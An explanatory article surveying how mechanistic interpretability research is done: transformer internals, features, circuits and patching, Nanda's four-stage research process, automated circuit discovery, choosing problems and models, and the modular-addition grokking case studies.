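# How to do mechanistic interpretability research: the published advice on process and method

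## What interpretability researchers do and who has written advice for them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, using the network's weights and activations. Weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Developers design the training procedure but do not write the computation it produces, so they usually cannot explain how a model arrives at a given answer. Researchers disagree about how much the word "mechanistic" should cover, but most work under that name involves examining a trained model's internals and intervening on them.

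### How a transformer computes

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a capable model continues the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The vector at each position has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

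If one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, the vector at a given position after $L$ layers is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) parts of layer $\ell$. A final matrix converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each term contributed to the score for "basketball".

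Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, move information between positions. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head draws on, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it carries over from them. Elhage and colleagues emphasised that one can study these two things separately. In the example, the model predicts the next word from the vector at "of", so some head has to bring information there from "Michael Jordan". MLP layers work on each position alone, and researchers associate them with recalling facts and combining simpler concepts into new ones. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a case in which internal signals for "Michael Jordan" and for "sport" combine into one for "discussion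 about basketball".

Researchers read an activation by recording one of these vectors, such as the one at "Jordan" after the tenth layer. They change it by overwriting the vector partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue from there. TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda originally developed, lets researchers do both. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. In activation patching, the researcher copies in an activation from a different run. For example, a researcher could record the vector at "Woods" in "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" and insert it at "Jordan". If the model now answers "golf", the patched vector carried information that the model uses to choose the sport.

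### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. For example, "this person plays basketball" could be a feature, and how strongly it is present would depend on how far the vector at "Jordan" points in a certain direction. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language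 models.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For the Jordan sentence, it might consist of a few MLP layers that link the name to a sport and a few heads that carry the result to the final position. The explanation is faithful as far as it matches what the model does.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A researcher could collect the activation vectors at the surnames of several hundred athletes and fit a classifier that separates the basketball players from the golfers. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about each athlete's sport, but the model may not use it.

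A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One common way to compute it is to subtract the average activation over prompts about golf from the average over prompts about basketball. Adding this vector while the model processes the Tiger Woods sentence may push its answer toward "basketball".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance. They look at which elements are active at "Jordan" and use other texts to work out what each one responds to. By mid-2024 researchers had used SAEs on models with billions of parameters and obtained millions of candidate features, though Barez and colleagues warn that many such features may be illusory or play no causal role.

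### Why the work needs advice on process

Interpretability researchers seldom know the right answer in advance. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve the score on an established benchmark. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that interpretability has no comparable signal of success and no agreed standards. For example, nobody has a known correct explanation of how a model gets from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" to check a proposed one against. Researchers can partly get around this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property, but a method that works on a property trained in this way may still fail on one that arose naturally.

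The true answer can also be one that no researcher would have guessed. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo a fixed value, as a clock does with hours. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda explained that the network represented the inputs as rotations around a circle and composed the rotations with trigonometric identities, so the wrap-around needed no separate step. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same result as a warning, since a person would have expected ordinary addition with carries.

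Simple experiments on a small model also take only minutes, and there are a great many to choose from. GPT-2 Small, a common test subject, has 144 attention heads. If none of them mattered for some behaviour and a researcher tested each one with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about seven would look important by chance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that, without a precisely stated target, even a well-designed metric may validate structure that barely differs from a random baseline.

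Plausible explanations are easy to find, and Nanda said in the interview that it is "so, so easy to trick yourself". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in small networks. A third study later concluded that both were partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. The networks performed a mathematical operation that the researchers had specified, so the confusion wasn't caused by the size or messiness of a commercial language model. Researchers use the term interpretability illusion for a result that looks like an explanation of the model but comes from the method, the data or chance.

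### The guides and what they rest on

The earliest advice appeared in research reports. When Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began a series of essays on circuits in March 2020, they wrote that the field had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results. They proposed that researchers study a network as biologists study an organism, and make falsifiable claims about small parts of it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

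The essay also contains a worked case. To show that certain neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues

- generated images that excite the neurons as strongly as possible,
- inspected the photographs that excite them most,
- tried synthetic curves,
- rotated the images to see whether neighbouring detectors took over,
- read the detection algorithm off the incoming weights,
- checked which later neurons use the output, and
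- rebuilt the detector by setting the weights by hand.

The essay offers these checks as a general toolkit, and none is specific to curves. The advice rests on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, and most of the examples come from one network. Olah and colleagues conceded that they had only anecdotal evidence that the same features appear in other networks.

Elhage and colleagues took the programme to language models and set an example by starting small. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP parts, and planned to apply the findings to larger models. In these toy models they found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in a text and "Michael" comes up again, the head raises the score for "Jordan". Nanda told The Inside View that such heads occur in basically every model examined, up to 70 billion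 parameters, and he counted this among the best vindications of starting small. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of this strategy: they had made far less progress on MLP layers, which all full-size models contain.

Neel Nanda, who was at Anthropic with Olah and later moved to Google DeepMind, has written most of the advice specifically about process. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith list what a beginner should know (linear algebra, some probability and calculus, the PyTorch programming library, how to write GPT-2 from scratch) and add that most people overestimate how much they need. In his getting-started guides of 2022 and 2023, Nanda turned to practice, advising readers to spend at least a third of their time running code and to look for evidence against their own hypotheses. In 2025 he published a three-part sequence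 on the research process and a longer career guide. The career guide divides a research project into four phases, from finding an idea to writing up the result. It also describes three stages of learning the field: at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the researcher moves to another project unless the current one is going very well. By the end of that year Nanda had also turned toward a more pragmatic programme in which research is judged by its use on specific problems.

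Nanda based these guides on his own projects and on years of supervising newcomers, many of them through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. In the 2023 interview, he gave an early form of this advice, describing three modes of work: confirming a hypothesis, trying to break it, and "gaining surface area", which means plotting things and following your curiosity while the system is still confusing. He said the third had been the most productive for him. His testimony is valuable because he has watched many projects succeed and fail, but we don't know how the same projects would have gone under different advice, and his trainees had already come through a selective application.

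Technical best-practice papers have a firmer basis but cover less. The best-known example is a 2024 paper by Fred Zhang and Nanda on activation patching. Lan and colleagues cite it for the finding that the choice of altered prompt changes the outcome, and they note that the choice of metric can also change how components rank in apparent importance. Anyone with the model can check such claims, but a paper on patching doesn't help a researcher decide whether a behaviour is worth studying or when to give up.

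Two academic surveys describe techniques and known results more than how to run a project. Javier Ferrando and colleagues wrote one in 2024, a technical primer on transformer language models that the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, assigns in a university course to give students a common notation. Daking Rai and colleagues wrote the other, a practical review for beginners organised by research task. In another survey, Sawant and Krejčí followed a published protocol for scoping reviews and, as that protocol permits, did not appraise the quality of the studies they included. Barez and colleagues are more critical in theirs. They observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility, propose a framework for evaluating claims, and supply code notebooks that reproduce key findings.

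*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, is the closest the field has to a collective statement. Sharkey and colleagues, 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, divide reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. If validation fails, the researcher revises the decomposition or the hypothesis. The review is informed opinion but not quite a consensus, since according to a note at the front, it does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author.

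In 2026 several groups began calling for shared standards, but they proposed different ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* asks researchers to state the exact causal quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Orgad and colleagues ask what decision a finding makes possible. Their checklist runs from defining a goal to beating standard baselines, which are simpler alternatives such as prompting. *Position* (2026), which deals with explainability in general, asks for precise definitions, falsifiable claims and tests of faithfulness, and cites a 2023 review in which one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability,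 and finds that none currently satisfies all three.

Lan and colleagues come closest to assessing the guides. They credit Nanda's writing and ARENA, a public training curriculum, with teaching people how to do the research, but argue that neither gives an outsider a systematic way to audit a finished study. Their own guidelines are only high-level because they think it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice.

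Most of the process advice comes from experience and has not been tested. The guides contain no comparison between researchers who followed them and researchers who did not, and such a comparison would be hard to run because projects differ and good outcomes are difficult to score. Agreement between the guides is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share authors. Nanda is an author of the 2021 framework, the patching paper and the 2025 review as well as his own guides, and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford is an author of three of the 2026 works. Experiments can test the narrower advice, for example by checking whether a given control catches false results, whether a metric is stable, or whether a simple baseline does as well as an elaborate method. Lan and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own proposal, writing that nobody should adopt or trust an audit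 system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

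## The stages of a research project

Many interpretability projects begin before the researcher has a claim to test, so advice on process has to cover how to find one. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides a project into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Each stage has its own goal, or north star, which helps the researcher decide what to do next. Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote the post, says the approach has worked for him and others but may not work for everyone.

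### What happens at each stage

In ideation, the researcher goes from an interest in some area to a question or domain to work on, such as what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. This may take a long search, or almost no time if a mentor supplies the problem. The researcher should keep asking what others already know about the problem and what remains open. Beginners often go wrong by holding out for the best possible project. Nanda advises them to take a suggestion from a mentor or extend a published paper, and to develop a taste for good problems later.

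Exploration starts when the researcher has a topic but doesn't yet know what to ask about it. To gain information, Nanda recommends running many experiments quickly without worrying about which one is best. With the chat model, a researcher might compare activations before and after fine-tuning, or vary the prompt and look for anything odd. Researchers should keep asking themselves "am I getting enough information per unit time?" and try something else if they haven't learned anything recently. The stage ends when the researcher can write down specific hypotheses and has some idea of what evidence would show whether they are true. One hypothesis might be that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token that marks the end of the user's turn. Researchers typically go wrong by becoming attached to one or two ideas and starting to test as soon as one looks plausible,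 while there are still unexplained anomalies.

In the understanding stage, the researcher looks for evidence for and against these hypotheses. In the chat example, the researcher could replace the activation at the end-of-turn token with one from another conversation and see whether the reply changes subject. If it does, the researcher still has to check that other disturbances at that position don't have the same effect. The question is now "what am I learning and is it relevant?" Researchers most often fail here by not being sceptical enough, which is hard to notice because it feels like ordinary research. The stage ends when the researcher is fairly convinced that the hypotheses are true or false.

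Distillation starts at that point. The researcher reduces the project to a few claims, assembles evidence that would persuade a sceptical outsider, and publishes a write-up. Persuading an outsider is harder than convincing oneself, partly because the outsider hasn't seen all the small results that shaped the researcher's opinion. It helps to ask what one could be missing and which other hypotheses would explain the same observations. Some researchers leave the writing until the last minute, while others think about conference reviewers from the start and choose questions that look good over questions that matter.

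### Why beginners get stuck

Junior researchers often stall early in a project, and Nanda thinks this is because they have misjudged which stage they are in. They think they should have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they don't. It is reasonable to expect these in the understanding stage, but the researchers are still exploring. For example, someone who has no hypothesis after three days of studying a chat model may conclude that the project is failing, even if they have learned a lot about the model. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan should be.

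Nanda's solution is to have a set of standard exploratory experiments to fall back on and to choose between them by how much the researcher is likely to learn from each. His explanation of why beginners get stuck is plausible, but it rests on one supervisor's observations. Beginners may also stall because they chose a bad problem or because each experiment takes too long to code. Nanda regards getting stuck as largely a matter of skill.

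Projects also move back and forth between the stages, which Nanda considers normal. A researcher testing a hypothesis may realise that it was badly posed, or get a strange result, and go back to exploring for a while. While writing, researchers often notice missing experiments, and sometimes they find that the truth is much messier than they thought.

Exploring also involves some testing. In the 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda said that it is hard to notice what is surprising if you have no idea what is going on. He recommended holding several hypotheses from early on while expecting that all of them are probably wrong. A researcher who explores this way is already making small guesses and checking them. The main changes in the understanding stage are that the guesses become more precise and the researcher tries harder to refute them.

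### Learning the skills in order

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether one has done them well:

- **Minutes to hours:** writing, running and debugging an experiment, and interpreting its result.
- **Days:** understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results.
- **Weeks:** choosing which experiment to do next, knowing when to abandon a direction, and recognising a bad idea without doing a project on it.
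- **Months:** coming up with good research ideas.

People learn from feedback, so Nanda recommends learning the skills in roughly this order. Beginners who need one of the slow skills to get started should find a way around it, so he tells newcomers to borrow their first problems. The grouping is rough. Interpreting one experiment takes minutes, but he notes that it takes much longer to learn to spot results that only seem to support a claim.

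Nanda's training plan of basics, throwaway projects and sprints follows this order. In the first month or less, the beginner codes a simple transformer from scratch and learns a few core techniques, such as activation patching, linear probing and using SAEs that other people have trained. Nanda warns that people from academic backgrounds often spend months reading papers before writing any code.

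The throwaway projects give practice only in exploration and understanding. One is to replicate a paper that traced a model's refusals to a single direction in its activations, and then try the method on a newer model. Another is to take a model trained to keep a word secret and try to find the word with as many methods as possible. Replications mostly give practice in testing hypotheses, and open-ended puzzles give practice in exploring, so Nanda wants beginners to do some of both. He also wants them to spend at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked and what they would do differently. He expects the first project to be badly chosen and advises against getting attached to it. However, people who drop every idea at the first difficulty never learn how to get unstuck.

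In the sprints, the researcher also starts to practise choosing problems and writing up results. Each sprint ends with a post-mortem and a deliberate decision about whether to continue. Nanda's default is to change projects, because people find it hard to give up on work they have already put time into. A project that keeps going well can extend over several sprints and become a full-length one. The first sprint begins after about two months, even at the slowest pace the plan allows.

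The main evidence for the plan is Nanda's report that people new to the field can often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months in his mentoring programme. But he had selected these people, and they met a mentor every week, so we can't judge from their success how well the plan works for someone learning alone. A reader who commented on *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), the second post in the sequence, described learning the stages in reverse, becoming passable first at distillation, then understanding, exploration and finally ideation. That agrees with Nanda's view that coming up with good ideas takes longest to learn, but it suggests that beginners could practise writing earlier than he recommends. This is only one reader's experience, but the plan is also based largely on Nanda's own.

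### Mindsets for the whole project

The second post is about habits that matter at every stage. Nanda names three: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast.

Truth-seeking means making an active effort to find out how a result could be wrong. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough, although he doesn't say how he arrived at the figure. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for its results that the authors didn't test. He finds it helpful to think in Bayesian terms. If $A$ and $B$ are two hypotheses and $E$ is an observation, then

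$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

An observation favours $A$ over $B$ only to the extent that it is more likely under $A$. For example, if the observation is 90 per cent likely under $A$ and 80 per cent likely under $B$, the odds of $A$ rise by a factor of only 1.125, even though $A$ predicted it correctly. Nanda thinks that putting explicit numbers on everything is usually overkill, but the formula is a reminder to ask what the rival hypothesis would have predicted.

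The right amount of scepticism depends on the stage. During exploration, researchers should put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet", but they can believe something false for a few days without much harm if they keep checking. Too much scepticism at this stage is also a mistake, because following up an unproven idea helps them design good experiments. In the understanding stage, the work should become more quantitative, and any case studies should use randomly chosen examples. Nanda makes an exception for claims that something exists, because one good example is enough to prove them. During distillation, truth-seeking means reporting negative results and discussing limitations openly.

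Prioritisation means choosing actions by how well they serve the current goal. Nanda writes down goals for the whole project (months), for its current part (weeks) and for the next few days. He recommends checking at least once a day whether the current task is still the most important one, and otherwise working without worrying about it. Some people get stuck on unproductive details and need to move on sooner, while others keep waiting for a perfect opportunity and never start. He tells readers to work out which group they belong to and ignore the advice meant for the other group.

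Moving fast mostly means reducing the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. For example, a researcher can debug code on a small model before running it on a large one, or train on a little data first to see whether there is any effect. Nanda also suggests asking how to find out as quickly as possible if a direction is doomed. But sloppy code written for speed introduces bugs that take longer to fix later, and during distillation, a slow experiment that settles the question may be the better choice. At every stage, the researcher has to proceed without knowing the right next step, so Nanda advises making a best guess, acting on it and noticing when it no longer looks like the best option. He adds that bad decisions are acceptable for beginners because most of the value of their early projects is in what they learn.

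### Other accounts of the process

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work differently, based on a workflow reconstructed from several earlier studies that had found circuits. The researcher first picks a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. Next, the researcher represents the network as a graph, choosing whole layers, attention heads or single neurons as its nodes. The researcher then runs many patching experiments to remove as many unnecessary components and connections as possible. These steps are repeated with a slightly different dataset or level of detail until the researcher is satisfied with the explanation of what remains.

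Sharkey and colleagues set out a sequence of decomposing, describing and validating, in which the researcher starts with the network rather than a behaviour and asks what its parts do. They contrast this with concept-based interpretability, in which the researcher starts with a concept, such as deception, and looks for components that correspond to it.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate workflow for each kind of question. To find out whether a model represents a particular feature, such as whether a text is in French, the researcher states the hypothesis and tests it, often with a probe. To find out which features a model represents, the researcher collects observations, such as the texts that activate each element of an SAE, and interprets them. For circuits, the review describes five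 steps similar to those of Conmy and colleagues, but adds a formal evaluation at the end. A fourth workflow repeats a feature or circuit study across models or tasks to see whether the finding generalizes.

| Account | Starting point | Steps | Reasons to repeat or go back | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | An area of interest | Choose a problem, explore, test hypotheses, write up | A badly posed hypothesis, a strange result, a gap found while writing | A public write-up |
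| Conmy and colleagues | An observed behaviour | Fix the behaviour, dataset and metric; define the graph; patch | An unsatisfactory explanation of the components | A circuit and an account of its parts |
| Sharkey and colleagues | A trained network | Decompose, describe, validate | A hypothesis that fails validation | Validated descriptions of the parts |
| Rai and colleagues, for features | A suspected feature or a set of activations | State and test a hypothesis, or observe and explain; evaluate | Other layers or models to check | A feature label with a measure of its quality |
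| Rai and colleagues, for circuits | A behaviour the model performs accurately | Choose behaviour and dataset, define the graph, localise, interpret, evaluate | A rejected hypothesis about a component | A circuit tested for faithfulness, minimality and completeness |

Of these accounts, only Nanda's includes a stage for writing up and a period before the researcher has a question. The others are more specific about what to do once the question is clear.

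### One sentence taken through two workflows

GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a larger two-digit number, and not with 17 or less. Conmy and colleagues use an earlier study of this behaviour, by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, to illustrate their workflow. In the first step, the researchers assembled many sentences of this form and measured the behaviour as

$$\sum_{y > 17} P(y) \; - \sum_{y \le 17} P(y)$$

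where $P(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending $y$. The graph included attention heads and MLP layers. For the patching experiments, the researchers prepared altered sentences that gave the model no reason to rule out any ending. They concluded that MLP layers late in the network perform the comparison, and that earlier components, including some attention heads, identify the year. They then worked out the role of each group. Some early components respond to "17", and later ones raise the scores of years above 17.

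A researcher following Nanda's stages would begin by asking whether a sentence about the dates of wars is worth studying. In exploration, they might try sentences about prices or ages and look at the probabilities the model gives to possible endings. Suppose they found that it gives much higher probability to numbers just above 17 than to other numbers. The model could be comparing numbers, or it could have learned roughly how long wars last. The metric above might not distinguish these hypotheses, because it adds up all the probability above 17 regardless of how it is distributed. In the understanding stage, the researcher would look for sentences on which the two hypotheses make different predictions, perhaps about dynasties, which can last for most of a century.

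The workflow of Conmy and colleagues covers little of this. It starts after someone has noticed a behaviour and doesn't help with deciding whether to study it or when to give up. Nanda's stages don't specify a metric, a level of detail or how large an effect has to be. These choices can determine the result. Rai and colleagues use as their worked example a well-known study of the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers in that study left MLP layers out of the graph to concentrate on attention heads. Anyone who used the same graph for the war sentence would have excluded the layers that Hanna, Liu and Variengien think perform the comparison.

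Both workflows also leave the researcher to judge when to stop. Nanda's researcher stops testing when fairly convinced, and Conmy and colleagues' researcher stops when satisfied. Rai and colleagues give more explicit criteria, asking whether the circuit alone behaves like the full model, whether all of its parts are necessary, and whether it leaves anything out. They also want each component's supposed role to be tested. In the Mary and John study, for example, path patching singled out 26 attention heads, and the researchers thought that some of these copy the name they attend to. They examined what those heads would write into the residual stream and found the input name among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Sharkey and colleagues set a harder standard. They define understanding as the ability to use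 knowledge of the mechanism to predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

### Evidence from automating the steps

The patching step has the most direct evidence behind it, because Conmy and colleagues automated it and measured the results. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph $G$ and works backward from the output. It removes a connection $e$ from the current circuit $H$ if

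$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from those of the full model, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. On the war sentences, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in theirs.

This shows that software can reproduce what people found using the same workflow, but not that the people were right. Two other tests are more informative about accuracy because they used tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. On both, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but performed poorly when it replaced them with values from other inputs. The metric also mattered. A task-specific metric improved the results for one behaviour, but on sentences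 like the one about Mary and John, ACDC did worse with the metric that the original researchers had used. So the patching step can work well, but this depends on choices that the workflow leaves to the researcher.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) automated much more of the process. Their system uses language-model agents to generate hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and revise whatever failed. It draws its hypotheses from a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work, rather than from a separate exploration stage. Like Nanda's researcher, it can go back to change the hypothesis or redo the experiment. In one case, it identified an attention head that seemed to help a small language model answer questions about what another person believes. Setting that head's output to zero reduced the model's accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34.

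The system also reproduced experiments from 16 existing papers more reliably than two other AI systems, according to ratings by human experts and a language model. But the hypotheses in those papers were already known, so these reproductions can't show whether researchers can skip exploration. The case studies are more relevant to that question, and they suggest that a process that starts with hypotheses can find real effects when it has a large literature to draw on. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the system with a version that explores a model before forming hypotheses.

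## Choosing a problem and a model to study

The guides give practical advice on choosing a question and a model to study it in. Their advice about models has changed a lot since 2022, because researchers disagree about whether findings in small or artificial networks carry over to the models that companies deploy.

### First problems and later ones

Nanda recommends that beginners borrow their first problem from a mentor or a published paper, and they can choose how much to add to it. For example, looking for the single direction behind refusals in a newer model is fairly easy, because they can reuse the original paper's prompts. Looking for a direction that controls some other behaviour is harder, because it requires a new dataset. Nanda also suggests training published "truth probes", which predict from activations whether a statement is true, on a newer model and then trying to break them.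 He advises beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, and not to worry about originality while they are still learning.

After several projects, researchers should start to practise coming up with their own ideas. Nanda recommends setting aside at least an hour with a blank document and writing down at least 20 ideas, without worrying about quality. A running list of odd results and unanswered questions from earlier projects and reading helps. The researcher then rates each idea out of 10, on gut feeling if necessary. Anyone with a mentor or collaborators should ask them for ratings too, finish their own before looking, and then discuss the ideas whose ratings differ most.

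For the few ideas at the top of the list, Nanda suggests some more specific questions:

- What would success look like?
- How surprising would it be to work on this for a month and find nothing interesting?
- What skills, models, data and computing power does it need?
- How does it compare with the closest earlier work?

Nanda promised a separate post on choosing problems, but as of early 2026 it was not among the four posts in *How I Think About My Research Process*.

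### Research taste

Researchers often call the ability to make these choices well "research taste". *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah contrasted taste with technique, such as programming and training models, and said taste is probably harder to develop.

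Nanda's third post in *My Research Process* defines research taste more broadly, to include the judgment behind any open-ended decision in a project, such as whether an anomaly is worth following up or whether an experiment will settle a question. He thinks this judgment comes from gut feeling, knowledge of the field's concepts and techniques, an idea of which problems matter, and enough conviction to continue after setbacks. He warns that people usually develop conviction well before good judgment. Many of those he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing a few of those ideas fail tends to help them.

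Olah and Nanda both think taste takes a long time to learn, because researchers find out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. Olah suggests exercises that provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. In one, a mentor rates the researcher's ideas from 1 to 10 and they discuss their disagreements. In another, when someone else publishes work on an idea from the researcher's list, the researcher compares the results with what they expected. Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking a question, and guessing a paper's methods and results before reading them.

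These exercises mostly teach people to agree with their mentors and with published papers. Olah partly addresses this problem by asking readers to consider how their own research community may have been wrong in recent years. He also quotes replies from people who disagree with him. In one, Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, wrote that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors, and that much of his best work began with ideas that others had called useless. Olah saw some truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to talk about them.

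Taste also goes out of date. Someone who developed it from Nanda's guides in 2023 would have learned to like toy problems, but by 2025 Nanda was advising people to avoid them.

### Addition modulo 113

The best-known success with a toy model is the network that adds numbers on a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

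To find out what the network had learned, the team examined its weights and activations. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents each input $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, using the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

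$$\sin(x+y) = \cos x \sin y + \sin x \cos y$$

The final matrices apply a similar identity to give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on frequency $k$.

A smaller modulus shows why the right answer gets the highest score. Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 2. With frequencies 1 and 2 and equal weights, the scores are:

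| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(2\pi(9-c)/7)$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $\cos(4\pi(9-c)/7)$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

When $c$ is 2, $9-c$ is 7, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine reaches its maximum of 1. Every other answer leaves a fraction of a turn and scores less. The second frequency helps because 1 and 3, which score close to the right answer on the first frequency, score badly on the second. This raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, any single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, so the network benefits from using several.

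Nanda and colleagues found that this formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. They also tested it by intervening. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are), while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

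The explanation also helped them understand grokking. They followed the five frequencies through training and found that the network built the circuit gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement on those pairs came afterward, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. The team acknowledged that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that these measures apply only to small networks on one task.

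### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks can learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar one-layer networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. Another with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are, learned a different algorithm that they call the Pizza.

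The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. Both pairs have their midpoints on the line that runs through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line closest to the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which MLP layers compute easily, while the Clock has to multiply the inputs together. For each frequency, the Pizza gives answer $c$ the score

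$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

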